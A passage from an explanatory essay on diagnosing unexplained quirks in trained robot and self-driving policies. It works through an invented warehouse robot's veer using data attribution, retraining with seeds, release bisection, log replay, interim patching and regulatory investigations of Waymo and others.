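Suppose the warehouse developers rank their recordings by influence on the veer, and the pallet week comes out on top. Nautiyal's checks, adapted to robots, suggest several comparisons they should make before they believe it:

- **Gradient size.** They should rank the recordings by gradient size alone. If the pallet week comes top again, the veer may have nothing to do with its high score.
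- **Another behaviour.** They should repeat the ranking for something unrelated, such as stopping at the end of a corridor. Recordings that top both lists may simply be influential in general.
- **Simple alternatives.** They should see whether choosing recordings with sunny doorways, or recordings that look like the veers, works just as well.
- **Real examples of the quirk.** They should build the target from veers that actually happened. In Nautiyal's test, a target built from an artificial example sometimes pointed the wrong way.
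- **Coverage and detail.** They should check that the compressed gradients cover the relevant parts of the network and that recordings can receive different scores. An early version of Nautiyal's software left out the weights for the planted word entirely.
- **Repetition.** They should use several training seeds and fresh sets of rollouts, and report how much the ranking changes.

The developers could also plant a small, harmless habit in a copy of the training data and see whether their method traces it to the planted examples. Failure would be a good reason to distrust the method's ranking for the real quirk, but success would be weaker evidence because an artificial habit may have a more concentrated cause than a natural one. Even a ranking that passes all these checks only lists possible causes, which the developers would have to confirm by retraining without them.

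Some causes would not appear on such a list. The pause that froze Cowling's robot arm was present in most of the recordings, so scoring whole recordings might not have singled any of them out. Scoring individual moments would have had a better chance of finding it. Other quirks may come from missing examples, such as the crashes absent from PlanT 2.0's training data.

Influence functions can estimate the effect of adding a recording as well as removing one, so they can help with missing examples if somebody collects a few candidates. The warehouse developers could record drivers going straight through sunny doorways and score those recordings before adding them. If the estimated effect is a sharp reduction in the veer, the original data probably contained too few such examples.

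## What do removing data and retraining from scratch prove?

If the warehouse developers delete the pallet week from the training data, train a new policy and watch it drive straight through sunny doorways, they still haven't proved that the pallet caused the veer. The new policy may drive straight only because it was trained with a different random seed.

Developers use "retraining" for at least four experiments, which answer different questions. In the table, "recipe" means everything that goes into training except the seed, including the data, objective, architecture and settings.

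| Experiment | If the veer disappears | If the veer remains |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training the old policy on corrective recordings | The new recordings can suppress the veer, but its origin is still unknown | The new recordings were too few or unsuitable, or the old weights resist the change |
| Remove the pallet week and train a new policy | The pallet week contributed, provided that policies trained with it nearly always veer | The veer doesn't need the pallet week, though other recordings may contain the same swerve |
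| Train again with the same recipe and a new seed | The recipe doesn't always produce the veer, so chance played a part in the original run | Something in the recipe probably makes the veer likely |
| Train on the same data with one design choice changed | The old choice contributed, at least in combination with this data | The veer doesn't depend on that choice |

Continued training gives the weakest evidence about where a behaviour came from. Further training on recordings of drivers going straight through sunny doorways would counteract a left veer whether the veer came from the pallet, a badly aimed camera or an unlucky random seed.

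Removing data is more informative, but mainly when the veer disappears. If the veer remains, another week with similar swerves may be enough to cause it. The developers can't try every combination of weeks, because twenty weeks of recordings have 1,048,576 possible subsets. Dass and colleagues call testing each subset infeasible in robotics, where every new policy also needs rollouts. Influence scores can suggest which combinations to try.

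### How many approaches, and how many policies?

The developers need many approaches to learn how often one policy veers, and many policies to learn what a recipe tends to produce. To tell a veer rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number of approaches they need with each policy is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 4% and 1%, n is about 420.

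Those 420 approaches still come from only one policy. Suppose 60% of policies trained with the original recipe, including the pallet week, veer. Then even if the pallet is irrelevant, a single retrained policy has a 40% chance of not veering, so one clean policy is weak evidence that the pallet caused the veer. If the pallet is irrelevant, the chance that four retrained policies are all clean is only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%.

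That calculation treats the 60% as known, but the developers would have to estimate it by retraining with the original recipe. Suppose six of ten such policies veer, and none of four trained without the pallet week do. If deleting the week made no difference, the six that veer could have been any six of the fourteen. The chance that all six would be among the original ten is about 7%, which is weaker evidence than 2.6%. If they trained ten policies without the week instead of four, and none veered, the chance would drop to about 0.5%.

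Reusing the old seed doesn't solve this problem. Deleting a week of recordings changes which ones the network trains on at each step, so the two runs soon diverge.

Testing fourteen policies with 420 approaches each would take 49 hours of driving, at thirty seconds per approach. If the developers only want to know whether a policy has the 4% veer, they could use the quicker test of 74 approaches calculated earlier. It would catch the 4% veer 95% of the time, but nearly half the time it would miss a veer that had shrunk to 1%.

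### Equal scores, different behaviour

The same recipe can produce policies with and without a veer because both often fit the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a recipe underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on data held back from training. In the warehouse, nearly every recording with sunlight on the floor might also show the pallet. A policy that swings left for the sunlight would then fit the recordings as well as one that swings left for the pallet. They would behave differently only at a sunny doorway with no pallet, which the held-back recordings hardly ever show.

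D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. On ordinary test images, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

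They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera that wasn't used in the training data than on the standard test.

The researchers contrast underspecification with a structural conflict, in which relying on the wrong cue improves the score on the training data, so every well-trained model should have the same defect. The warehouse developers can use this distinction to interpret their ten retrained policies. If all ten veer, the training recipe may well reward veering. If six do, the recipe allows veering but doesn't require it, and the pallet week may be one of several things that affect how often retraining produces it.

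### Seeds in robot policies

The robot arm that often failed to start moving is a clear example of underspecification in control. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared 930 real rollouts with the policies' errors on 25 held-back demonstrations. The four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 recordings differed by only about 1% in their average error in predicting the operator's actions, but the number of freezes in each policy's ten rollouts ranged from zero to eight.

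Prediction error on the held-out demonstrations couldn't reveal the freezing, because the operator always moved eventually. The correct prediction during the opening pause was to stay still, so a policy that tended to freeze did well on those frames. At 200 demonstrations, Diffusion Policy trained on the uncut recordings had the lowest prediction error of any group, but it succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts across all amounts of data.

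In a matched comparison, cutting the pause from the demonstrations raised success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, while the error on held-out demonstrations got slightly worse. The errors aren't strictly comparable because the trimmed demonstrations contain different frames, but they gave no indication of such a large improvement.

Among SmolVLA rollouts in which the arm did start moving, policies with lower prediction errors were much more likely to succeed. But a developer testing whether an edit removed a quirk still has to count how often the quirk itself occurs. Cowling proposes a test for freezing that takes less work: feed a policy the opening frames and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. This test is untried, so it may not predict what happens on the robot.

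Seeds can also change how a policy responds to its own mistakes. Cowling tested two policies trained with different seeds on the cut recordings of 100 demonstrations. Both nearly always missed the ball with their first grasp. One recovered well enough to reach the ball in 7 of 10 rollouts, and the other in 2 of 20.

*WorldToken* (2026) compares 25 pairs of robot policies that differ only in their training seed. Relative to their averages, prediction errors within a pair differed by at most 2.26% and success rates by up to 24.78%. The seed doesn't account for all of the difference in success rates, because repeated tests of a single policy also varied by up to 14.24%. The median difference in success between paired policies was only 1.74%.

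Other recent results suggest that seeds often matter little for overall success. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained policies with four vision networks, using three seeds for each, and the networks ranked in the same order with every seed. The largest spread across seeds in average success over twelve simulated tasks was from 28.22% to 32.28%. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), policies trained with three seeds had success rates within ten percentage points of each other on all four simulated tasks, and all reached 100% on one of them.

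Policies with similar success rates could still behave very differently. Two warehouse policies could each get through 98% of doorways even though only one of them veers. Stable success rates are therefore a reason to expect fewer surprises from a new seed, but they aren't evidence that a particular quirk will return.

### Removing more than the suspect

Even with plenty of seeds, removing data can change several things at once. PlanT 2.0's score on the long CARLA validation routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when Gerstenecker and colleagues left out recordings from Town13, where those routes are. Variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the drop, since both scores are averages over three training seeds, each with a standard deviation of 2.9.

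But Town13 supplied almost 40% of the recordings. To keep the amount of training the same, the researchers repeated the remaining recordings, so each appeared roughly 1.7 times as often. The policy might have done worse because it had never seen the streets of Town13, or because it had seen a narrower range of situations overall. Gerstenecker and colleagues mention both explanations, but we can't tell from their experiment which is right. TransFuser++ also did worse without Town13, falling from 4.94 to 2.12, but that comparison probably has the same problem.

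Two further sets of policies would separate the explanations:

- **New town:** replace the Town13 recordings with an equal number from another town, covering an equally wide range of traffic situations.
- **Town13 kept:** keep the Town13 recordings and remove the same number from the other towns.

If performance depends on familiarity with Town13, the new-town policies should score about 13 and those still trained on Town13 about 29. If it depends on the range of situations in the training data, the new-town policies should do well and the others badly. Intermediate scores for both would suggest that each explanation is partly right. All the policies should train for the same number of steps, with several seeds for each training set.

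The researchers could run a simpler check without training new policies, by driving both existing versions in a town that neither has seen. If the version trained with Town13 still did much better, familiarity with Town13 couldn't be the whole explanation.

The town experiment measured only driving scores, so it can't show whether training on Town13 affected the swerving at traffic cones. To find out, someone would have to repeat the cone tests on the policies trained without Town13.

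Cowling's edit to the robot arm's recordings was narrower. Cutting the pause removed 17.4% of the frames, and because the number of training steps stayed the same, training used each remaining frame about 21% more often. This extra repetition is unlikely to have stopped the freezing, because policies trained on the uncut recordings froze in at least 90% of rollouts whether training used each frame about 62 times (with 200 demonstrations) or 1,038 times (with 12).

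The main tests took place in dimmer light than the recordings. When Cowling tested five of the uncut policies in brighter light, without retraining them, they started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. The ablation is good evidence that the pause contributed to the freezing, but the unfamiliar lighting evidently made Diffusion Policy more likely to freeze too.

The warehouse developers could have a similar problem if the pallet week was also the only week with low winter sun. For comparison, they should delete the same amount of recordings from other weeks, ideally with as many sunny doorways. It would be better to keep the rest of the pallet week's recordings and replace only the swerves with new recordings of the same doorways, in the same light, without the pallet. If the veer then disappeared from nearly all the retrained policies, neither winter sun nor a smaller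 dataset would be a plausible explanation.

### Changing one design choice

Training a different network on the same recordings tests whether the quirk depends on the original network. The result is clearest when the quirk persists. Tseng and colleagues' Go program used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network and still misjudged rings of stones, so convolution isn't necessary for that mistake.

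If a behaviour disappears after retraining, the result is harder to interpret because design choices depend on each other. Cowling trained π0.5 in two ways that differed only in which weights could change. One used low-rank adapters, which add a small number of trainable weights to a frozen model, and the other trained the whole part of the model that generates movements. The adapter policies succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts and the others in 130 of 200.

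When Cowling raised the adapters' learning rate tenfold, one policy's success rose from 0 of 10 to 5 of 10. This was a single pilot, but it suggests that the adapters had done poorly largely because their learning rate suited the other method, rather than because adapters don't work for this task.

The warehouse developers could make the same mistake if they swapped the network, kept the old settings and found that the veer had gone. The new network might have learned less from the recordings. Before concluding that the old architecture caused the veer, they would need to check that the new network still drives well through doorways, and perhaps tune its settings separately.

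### What do old weights carry over?

A policy keeps some effects of its earlier training as it continues to train, but researchers disagree about how much. In reinforcement learning, *AltNet* (2025) describes a "primacy bias", in which policies learn too much from their early experience and have trouble learning from later data. Researchers often call this loss of the ability to learn "plasticity loss", and its precise cause is unknown.

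*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined two simulated movement tasks with noisy observations and found that plasticity loss was greatest very early in training. Its remedy is to reset the network periodically. A warehouse robot that learned by trial and error might therefore keep a leftward habit from its first hour even after the developers corrected its cause. Neither study tracked a particular habit this way, so this is a guess.

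Corrective training may fail to remove a quirk partly because of the training schedule rather than the weights. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained on a small part of the data before the full set end up less accurate than networks trained on the full set from scratch. Restarting the learning rate, so that updates to the weights become larger again, almost closes the gap. This may be worth trying before training a new policy.

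Evidence is mixed on whether vision-language-action models keep their earlier knowledge when they are trained further. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes a case in which training on robot actions damaged a model's knowledge of how words relate to images, until it could no longer describe the scene in front of it. The review considers the evidence on what survives such training to be thin. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that pretrained models resist forgetting as they learn new tasks.

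Both could be right, since a model may retain its movement skills and lose its ability to describe a scene. Resistance to forgetting is useful when developers want to keep a behaviour, but it could also help a quirk survive corrective training. Developers can't safely assume that further training will erase a habit, or that the habit will survive.

Developers who retrain a vision-language-action model "from scratch" usually start from published, pretrained weights, so every new policy inherits the same ones. D'Amour and colleagues found that inherited weights can matter in language models. They pretrained five copies of BERT with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one twenty times on tasks such as judging whether two sentences have similar meanings.

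The 100 resulting models for that task had similar test scores but differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. The correlation between a model's associations and US employment figures ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Models that shared a pretrained copy also tended to rely on these stereotypes to a similar degree. So if every retrained robot policy has the same quirk, the cause could be the pretrained weights they share rather than the developers' own recordings. Retraining from a different pretrained model, or from random weights, would help test this.

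### OpenAI Five and the fresh run

The largest public comparison between a repeatedly modified policy and one trained from scratch involves OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for playing Dota 2, a video game in which two teams each control five heroes. OpenAI Five beat the world champions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained it for ten months while repeatedly changing the game version, the network and its inputs (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

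Retraining from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so they modified the existing network using a method they call surgery. Where possible, they made the new policy π̂ satisfy π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o, so that it initially behaved exactly like the old policy π. For example, if they enlarged a layer, they set the weights from the new units to the next layer to zero, so the new units had no effect at first. They then continued training. This method must preserve the old policy's quirks as much as its skills.

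After more than twenty such operations, the researchers trained a new policy, called Rerun, from random weights, using the final version of the game, network and code. Rerun took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. The original policy had used about 770 petaflop/s-days by the time it beat the champions. These figures cover only the network updates, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost of training.

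Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when the researchers stopped it, while OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill level. This is good evidence that a fresh run with the final setup could do better than the edited network, with about a fifth of the computation. However, Rerun also benefited from what the researchers had learned during the first ten months.

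The comparison doesn't show what limited the older network. Rerun had new starting weights, but it also avoided the old game versions, the abandoned designs and a period of frantic changes to the learning rate before a tournament. Any of these differences could have mattered. Rerun was also a single run, so its result doesn't show how much fresh runs vary. Four such runs would have used about 600 petaflop/s-days of compute, not far short of the original's total.

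The researchers also didn't compare the two policies' habits systematically, but they found one odd leftover in OpenAI Five by accident. An early experiment had added 128 adjustable numbers to the network. Surgery made these hard to remove, so the researchers left them in place after abandoning the experiment. Setting all 128 to zero produced a policy that won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version, while random changes to the same numbers always made the policy worse. The researchers couldn't explain why setting them to zero helped.

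Rerun also had a problem that the original had not shown. Its skill declined as it began using the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its owner dies and that the enemy can then pick up. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the Rapier banned, the policy kept improving.

Berner and colleagues suspect that the order of training was responsible. In the original run, they had introduced the Rapier only after all five heroes fully shared their rewards. In Rerun, it was available from the start, and losing it to the enemy may have made individual rewards too erratic to learn from. They did not test this explanation, but another fresh run could, by withholding the Rapier until the heroes fully shared their rewards and keeping everything else as in Rerun.

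## In what order should a developer test possible causes?

Retraining from scratch took OpenAI two months, so few developers would want to start a diagnosis that way. Other tests take an afternoon and sometimes reveal the cause.

A rule for choosing the order comes from motorcycle repair. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013) assumes that exactly one part is faulty and that testing a part shows for certain whether it is the faulty one. If a part has probability p of being faulty and its test costs c, the mechanic should run the tests in increasing order of c/p. To see why, compare two consecutive tests. Running test 1 first wastes c₁ if the fault is in part 2, an expected loss of c₁p₂. Running test 2 first has an expected loss of c₂p₁. Test 1 should therefore go first if c₁p₂ < c₂p₁, or equivalently if c₁/p₁ < c₂/p₂.

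For an engine that idled badly, one mechanic's usual order of checks would have taken 50 minutes on average, compared with 32 minutes for the rule's order. The mechanic began with the idle-speed adjustment, although an air leak took the same 15 minutes to check and the mechanic thought it was twice as likely to be the cause. Across five symptoms and two mechanics, the rule would have saved an average of 14% of the time. These figures are based on the mechanics' estimates, not on timed repairs.

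Suppose the warehouse developers think there is a 50% chance that the veer comes from the training data, which would take 240 hours of retraining to test. They put the combined chance that it comes from the wheel controller, the camera or the route planner at 35%, and could check all three in six hours. Starting with those three would take 6 + 0.65 × 240 = 162 hours on average. Starting with the data would take 240 + 0.5 × 6 = 243 hours on average, even though the data are the most likely cause.

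The rule's assumptions often fail for robots, because one test can make the next easier, few tests are conclusive, and a behaviour can have several causes. The driverless-taxi company Zoox found 62 cases in which its vehicles had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near junctions. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several root causes, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. A developer who stopped after finding one of these would have left the others in place.

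The table compares the available methods. The costs are rough and assume a quirk about as rare as the 4% veer.

| Method | What it can establish | Access needed | Rough cost | Typical false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying logs | Whether the policy or a later component produced the movement | Logs of each component's inputs and outputs | No new rollouts | The policy looks innocent because the log lacks one of its inputs |
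| Swapping hardware | Whether the cause is in one robot's parts | A second robot | 100 rollouts or more | The camera looks innocent because both cameras have the same fault |
| Switching off a module | Whether hand-written code contributes | The surrounding code | 100 rollouts or more | The module looks guilty because something else changed too |
| Comparing releases | Which change exposed the quirk | Old releases that still run | About 100 rollouts per release tested | The change that exposed the quirk looks like its only cause |
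| Changing the scene | Trigger | The robot or a simulator | Dozens to hundreds of rollouts | The edited scene confuses the policy in a new way |
| Changing internal activity | Mechanism | The weights, and preferably a simulator | Hundreds to thousands of rollouts | The quirk stops because the whole policy has broken down |
| Data attribution | Candidates for the origin | The weights and training data | 25 to 100 rollouts showing the quirk, plus computation | Unusual recordings rank high for any behaviour |
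| Removing data and retraining | Origin in the data | Everything used in training | About 20 training runs | A lucky seed makes the removed data look guilty |
| Changing the design and retraining | Origin in the objective, architecture or training process | Everything used in training | About 20 training runs | The new policy has learned less of everything |

An explanation can fit all the evidence a developer has collected and still be false. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model explain π0.5's failures from a record of its internal features. The explanations matched the record 75% of the time but were right about the type of failure for only 33% of detected failures. When a physical robot performed a task with cups, the explanations were right about the failure in four of ten cases and described at least six of eight successful attempts as abnormal.

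### Tests that need no retraining

To replay a log, developers feed the recorded sensor readings back into the software and compare its output with what it produced at the time. *Process replay*, from comma.ai's documentation for its driver-assistance software, describes a test that runs a recorded stretch of driving through separate programs, including those for planning and radar, and compares each program's output with a known good replay. Polymath Robotics' *Replay Testing* offers a similar tool for ROS 2, a common software framework for robots.

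These tools are meant to catch unintended changes, but developers can also use replay to trace a veer back to its cause. If the policy commanded "straight" and the robot went left, the fault is in the wheel controller or the motors. If the policy commanded "left", the developers should look at the policy and at the images and targets it received. They should compare outputs only up to the start of the veer, because the images recorded after that show what the robot saw while veering and won't change if the replayed software steers differently.

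A developer can narrow down the cause by swapping hardware and checking whether the behaviour changes. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, give the example of a computer that can't print to a network printer. If it can print to a local one, that rules out many possible faults in the computer. The warehouse developers could run the same software on a second robot, or exchange two robots' cameras and see whether the veer moves to the other robot with the camera.

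Switching off a hand-written module is riskier, because the policy may depend on its output. A policy that has always received a target point from the route planner may behave strangely without one. It is safer to replace the planner's output with a fixed, sensible value, such as the centre of the doorway. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a guide for engineers who run large computer systems, also warns that a test can affect the results of later tests. Developers should therefore write down each change and undo it afterwards.

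### Comparing software releases

If an old release doesn't veer and the current one does, developers can use bisection to search for the first release that does. They test the middle release, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Searching sixteen releases takes only four tests.

Developers can often save tests by trying recent versions first. *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,172 bugs in three large software projects and found that half came from the most recent 0.69% of changes before the bug report. Using past bugs to choose which versions to test cut the number of tests by about 26% on average.

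Bisection assumes that every version before the change is good, that every later one is bad, and that the test reliably distinguishes them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that a flaky test can pass or fail on the same program. A test for a veer that occurs in 4% of approaches is flaky in this sense. With 74 approaches per release, the test misses the veer in an affected release 5% of the time, and one miss sends the search into the wrong half. If all four releases tested have the veer, the chance of classifying them all correctly is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Using 113 approaches per release raises that chance to about 96%.

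After finding the release that introduced the behaviour, a developer still has to find which change in it was responsible. Zeller (1999) describes a program that stopped working properly between two versions that differed by 178,000 lines. His method, delta debugging, narrows the search by testing parts of the difference. Saarland University teaching slides list difficulties with this, such as changes that work only in combination with others. A retrained network is even harder to divide, because a mixture of old and new weights may not work at all.

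Sometimes the timing of a fault makes a search for its cause unnecessary. On the night of 23 October 2021 Tesla sent a new release to cars in a test programme, and the next morning drivers began reporting false collision warnings and emergency braking. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), engineers could reproduce the fault at will by that evening. Tesla attributed it to the software running its video-processing neural networks. The release had broken the communication between two chips when a car woke from a low-power mode, so the networks ran irregularly and could output negative speeds for other vehicles.

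The release that first shows a quirk may not contain its whole cause. *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) distinguishes the change that introduced a bug from the first version in which the bug appeared. A library update can make a program fail without any faulty change to the program itself. Rodríguez-Pérez and Robles, who examined how 116 bugs arose, add that the lines developers edit to fix a bug are not always the ones that introduced it. Waymo found that a new prediction method made its cars pass school buses, but only in combination with an older feature. Going back to the old method would have hidden the older feature's role.

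### A full diagnosis of the warehouse robot

With invented numbers, the investigation of the veer might go like this.

A robot veered in 84 of the 2,000 logged approaches to doorways. The developers save the logs, the software and the weights, and make the robots drive more slowly near doorways. They then replay the logs of the 84 veers. In 81 of them, the policy commands a left turn before the robot has left its line. The other three logs have missing images. This rules out the wheel controller and the motors as the cause.

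A second robot running the same software veers in 9 of 200 approaches, so a single badly aimed camera can't be the explanation. The developers next test the route planner, which shifts its target point near doorways. They fix the target at the centre of each doorway and run 113 approaches in one afternoon without a veer. If the veer rate were still 4%, the chance of this would be about 1%, and someone starts writing a new planner.

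Later that afternoon, a colleague switches the old planner back on and runs another 113 approaches. The robot doesn't veer in those either, so changing the planner wasn't what stopped the veering. Something else about that afternoon did, possibly the overcast sky.

The developers return to the logs and sort the approaches by whether there was sunlight on the floor. The robot veered in 80 of 260 sunlit approaches (31%) and in 4 of the other 1,740. On the next bright day they alternate between opening and closing the blinds, and count 31 veers in 100 approaches with the blinds open and none in 100 with them closed. Now that they have found the trigger, every later test needs fewer approaches. For example, if a lamp imitating the sun also makes the robot veer 31% of the time, the chance of seeing no veers in 20 approaches is less than one in a thousand.

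The last release the developers know to be clean is 20, and the current release is 36. Under the lamp, release 28 is clean, 32 veers, 30 is clean and 31 veers, so the fault first appeared in release 31. The search takes 80 approaches, compared with the 452 it would have taken at ordinary doorways.

Release 31 changed the camera's exposure so that the robots' images would match the training recordings more closely. This helped in dim corridors, but it also made stripes of sunlight look as bright as they had in the recordings. When the developers restored the old exposure and changed nothing else, the robot veered in only 2 of 100 sunlit approaches. The policy's weights had not changed since release 20, so it already tended to veer before release 31, but the old exposure had mostly hidden this.

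For the mechanism, the developers rely on the simulator tests, which showed that the stripe acts largely through the bright-edge feature.

To find the origin, they rank the twenty weeks of training recordings by their influence on the start of a veer. The week with the pallet ranks first, and it does so again with a fresh set of rollouts, but not when they rank the weeks by gradient size alone. They then train ten policies on all the recordings and ten without the pallet week. Under the lamp, six of the policies trained on everything veer, compared with five of those trained without the pallet week.

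That result doesn't confirm the attribution. The developers next watch the recordings from the second-ranked week, when staff had parked trolleys to the right of two sunny doorways at shift change. Drivers had swung left around those too. This time the developers keep both weeks but replace the swerves with new recordings of the same doorways, in similar light, with nothing in the way. They train ten more policies, and none veers. A split this clean would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

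The swerves the developers removed had been correct driving, so they also test the new policies with a pallet beside a sunny doorway. The policies still go around the pallet. The thirty training runs took twelve hours each, 360 hours in total, and the tests under the lamp took another five.

The developers can now say that sunlight on the floor triggers nearly all the veers, largely through the bright-edge feature, and that the policy learned the habit from swerves in two weeks of recordings. The change of exposure made the habit visible. They still don't know why the robot veered four times without sunlight, or how the stripe affects the steering when the feature is off. Nobody trained a policy with only the trolley swerves removed, so they don't know whether the pallet alone would have been enough. They also don't know why four of the ten policies trained on all the recordings never learned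 the habit.

### When should developers patch first?

If a quirk could hurt somebody, waiting for an explanation is hard to justify. Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots makes 50,000 approaches a day and veers in 2,000 of them. If one veer in 10,000 hits a person, the fleet will have a collision every five days on average. The thirty training runs would take fifteen days on one machine, and the fleet would have about three collisions in that time.

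Google advises engineers to get a failing system working as well as possible before they look for the root cause, and to save the evidence meanwhile. Developers can often do this without altering the policy, by keeping the robot out of situations where its unexplained behaviour is dangerous. They need some idea of what triggers the behaviour, but they don't need to know its mechanism or origin.

Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive on 20 April 2026, after an empty car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and kept going, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a final remedy and left the space for the cause blank.

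Zoox has used both temporary restraints and a complete stop. In April 2024 two of its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard, and motorcycles ran into the back of them. Zoox took temporary measures the day after each crash and released new software for the test vehicles about three months later. In May 2025 an electric scooter hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi, which then started to move while the rider was on the ground beside it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* records that the company paused all its driverless vehicles and confirmed the root cause within a week. Stopping everything is the safest choice, but it is easier for a company with a few hundred vehicles than for one whose customers depend on the service every day.

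A patch for an unexplained behaviour may block only one of the ways the behaviour arises. The behaviour may then return in a slightly different form, as KataGo's mistake did when attackers found new kinds of ring. Zoox's first software update for the lane crossings dealt with only some of them, and the company released a second update six weeks later.

Patches can also destroy evidence. If the warehouse company added a rule against left turns near doorways, the robots would stop veering and people would eventually stop investigating, even though the policy might still be commanding the veers. The rule would also stop the robots from steering around a real pallet. Developers who install such a rule should log what the policy commanded as well as what the robot did, and keep counting the blocked veers.

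I would act without waiting for an explanation, but if the behaviour can injure people, I would keep the temporary restrictions until I could explain it. A harmless quirk, such as a slightly lopsided walk, may need only a patch or no action at all.

### What to save during training

The warehouse developers could work backwards only because somebody had kept the old releases and all the recordings. Much of the other useful evidence exists only during training, so developers have to save it before they know which quirk they will investigate.

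The developers should save the seeds, the version of the training code, and a list of which recordings the network trained on at each step. The seed alone may not be enough to reconstruct a run, because parallel calculations on graphics processors can give slightly different results each time. With the list, they can check, for example, whether the pallet week happened to come last.

Checkpoints are copies of the weights from different points in training. The developers could test each one under the lamp to find out when a habit appeared. A policy as large as π0.5 takes about 8.3 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a hundred checkpoints would need 830 gigabytes, which costs little to store compared with training the policy again. In reinforcement learning, the developers also need the experience collected between checkpoints. Policies trained with other seeds are worth keeping even if the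 company never uses them, because the developers can compare any that don't veer with the one that does.

Developers should record evaluation runs in full, including the sensor readings, the policy's random numbers, the planner's targets and the raw commands, because they can't replay a run from a success rate. *RAPT* (2026) used logs of 16 real failures of humanoid robots to sort each failure into one of 21 categories. Adding a single camera image to the joint and movement data made the diagnoses more accurate, partly because the image helped distinguish contact with an obstacle from a motor fault. If developers also ran the same test scenes on every release, they could look up when a quirk began without getting old software working again.

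Some causes don't appear in the software's history, so the warehouse company should note when staff move the trolleys, replace a lamp or take down the blinds.

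## What do unexplained quirks reveal about the limits of oversight?

The warehouse company could trace its robot's veer because it had the logs, the weights, the old releases and the training recordings. People outside the company would have much less evidence. Someone in the corridor could see the robot veer and might notice the sunlight, but couldn't test anything inside the policy. A regulator can make a company answer questions, but depends on that company for most of the evidence.

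### How US regulators find out

Consumer Reports (2026) points out in comments to NHTSA that US carmakers certify their own vehicles and that the agency mostly investigates once the cars are on the road. According to NHTSA's files, drivers' complaints prompted its investigation into Tesla's phantom braking, and media coverage prompted the one into Waymo's behaviour around school buses. A third investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), began with a report that companies must file after certain crashes involving automated driving.

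NHTSA learns of a habit that causes no crash only if somebody notices and reports it. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports of Waymo cars passing school buses came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. In a city without such cameras, Waymo's cars could have passed just as many buses without NHTSA hearing of it.

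### What NHTSA asked Waymo

In its letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of the incidents, its assessment of the causes and "failure mechanism(s)", and every test, simulation or study of the behaviour, including drafts. It also asked for every related design change since March 2020, the reasons for each, and any changes Waymo expected to make in the next 120 days. For each violation, Waymo had to provide "a brief explanation" of the system's decision-making. If the video didn't make the behaviour clear, Waymo had to add views of what the software had perceived and planned.

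A company that fails to answer fully can be penalised up to $27,874 per violation per day, or about $10 million a year for a single violation. Waymo could withhold legally privileged documents if it listed them, and could ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. NHTSA may therefore receive a causal explanation that the public never sees.

The letter's numbered requests don't name network weights or training data, although its definition of a document includes databases and program libraries. If a trained network made the decision, the brief explanation would be Waymo's interpretation of what the network did. Such an interpretation can fit the record and still be wrong, as Ahmed and colleagues found with π0.5.

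To test Waymo's account independently, NHTSA would have to replay the same encounters with the old and new prediction methods, each with the courtesy feature on and off. If the account is complete, the cars should behave like this:

| Prediction method | Courtesy feature on | Courtesy feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Car waits | Car waits |
| New | Car sometimes drives on | Car waits |

The November 2025 hotfix roughly created the conditions in the bottom right cell, and Waymo cars kept passing buses afterwards. These violations don't refute the account, because at least one of them followed a remote assistant's mistake. A replay could test the software without remote assistance.

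NHTSA would need the sensor logs, working copies of both releases and a simulator in which other road users react when the car behaves differently. It would be cheaper for NHTSA to choose the encounters and have Waymo run them while an independent engineer watched. NHTSA could include some that Waymo had not used to develop the fix. This would test which components were involved, but if the new prediction method is a trained network, finding where its mistakes came from would also require the training data and enough computing power to retrain it.

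### What the rules require before sale

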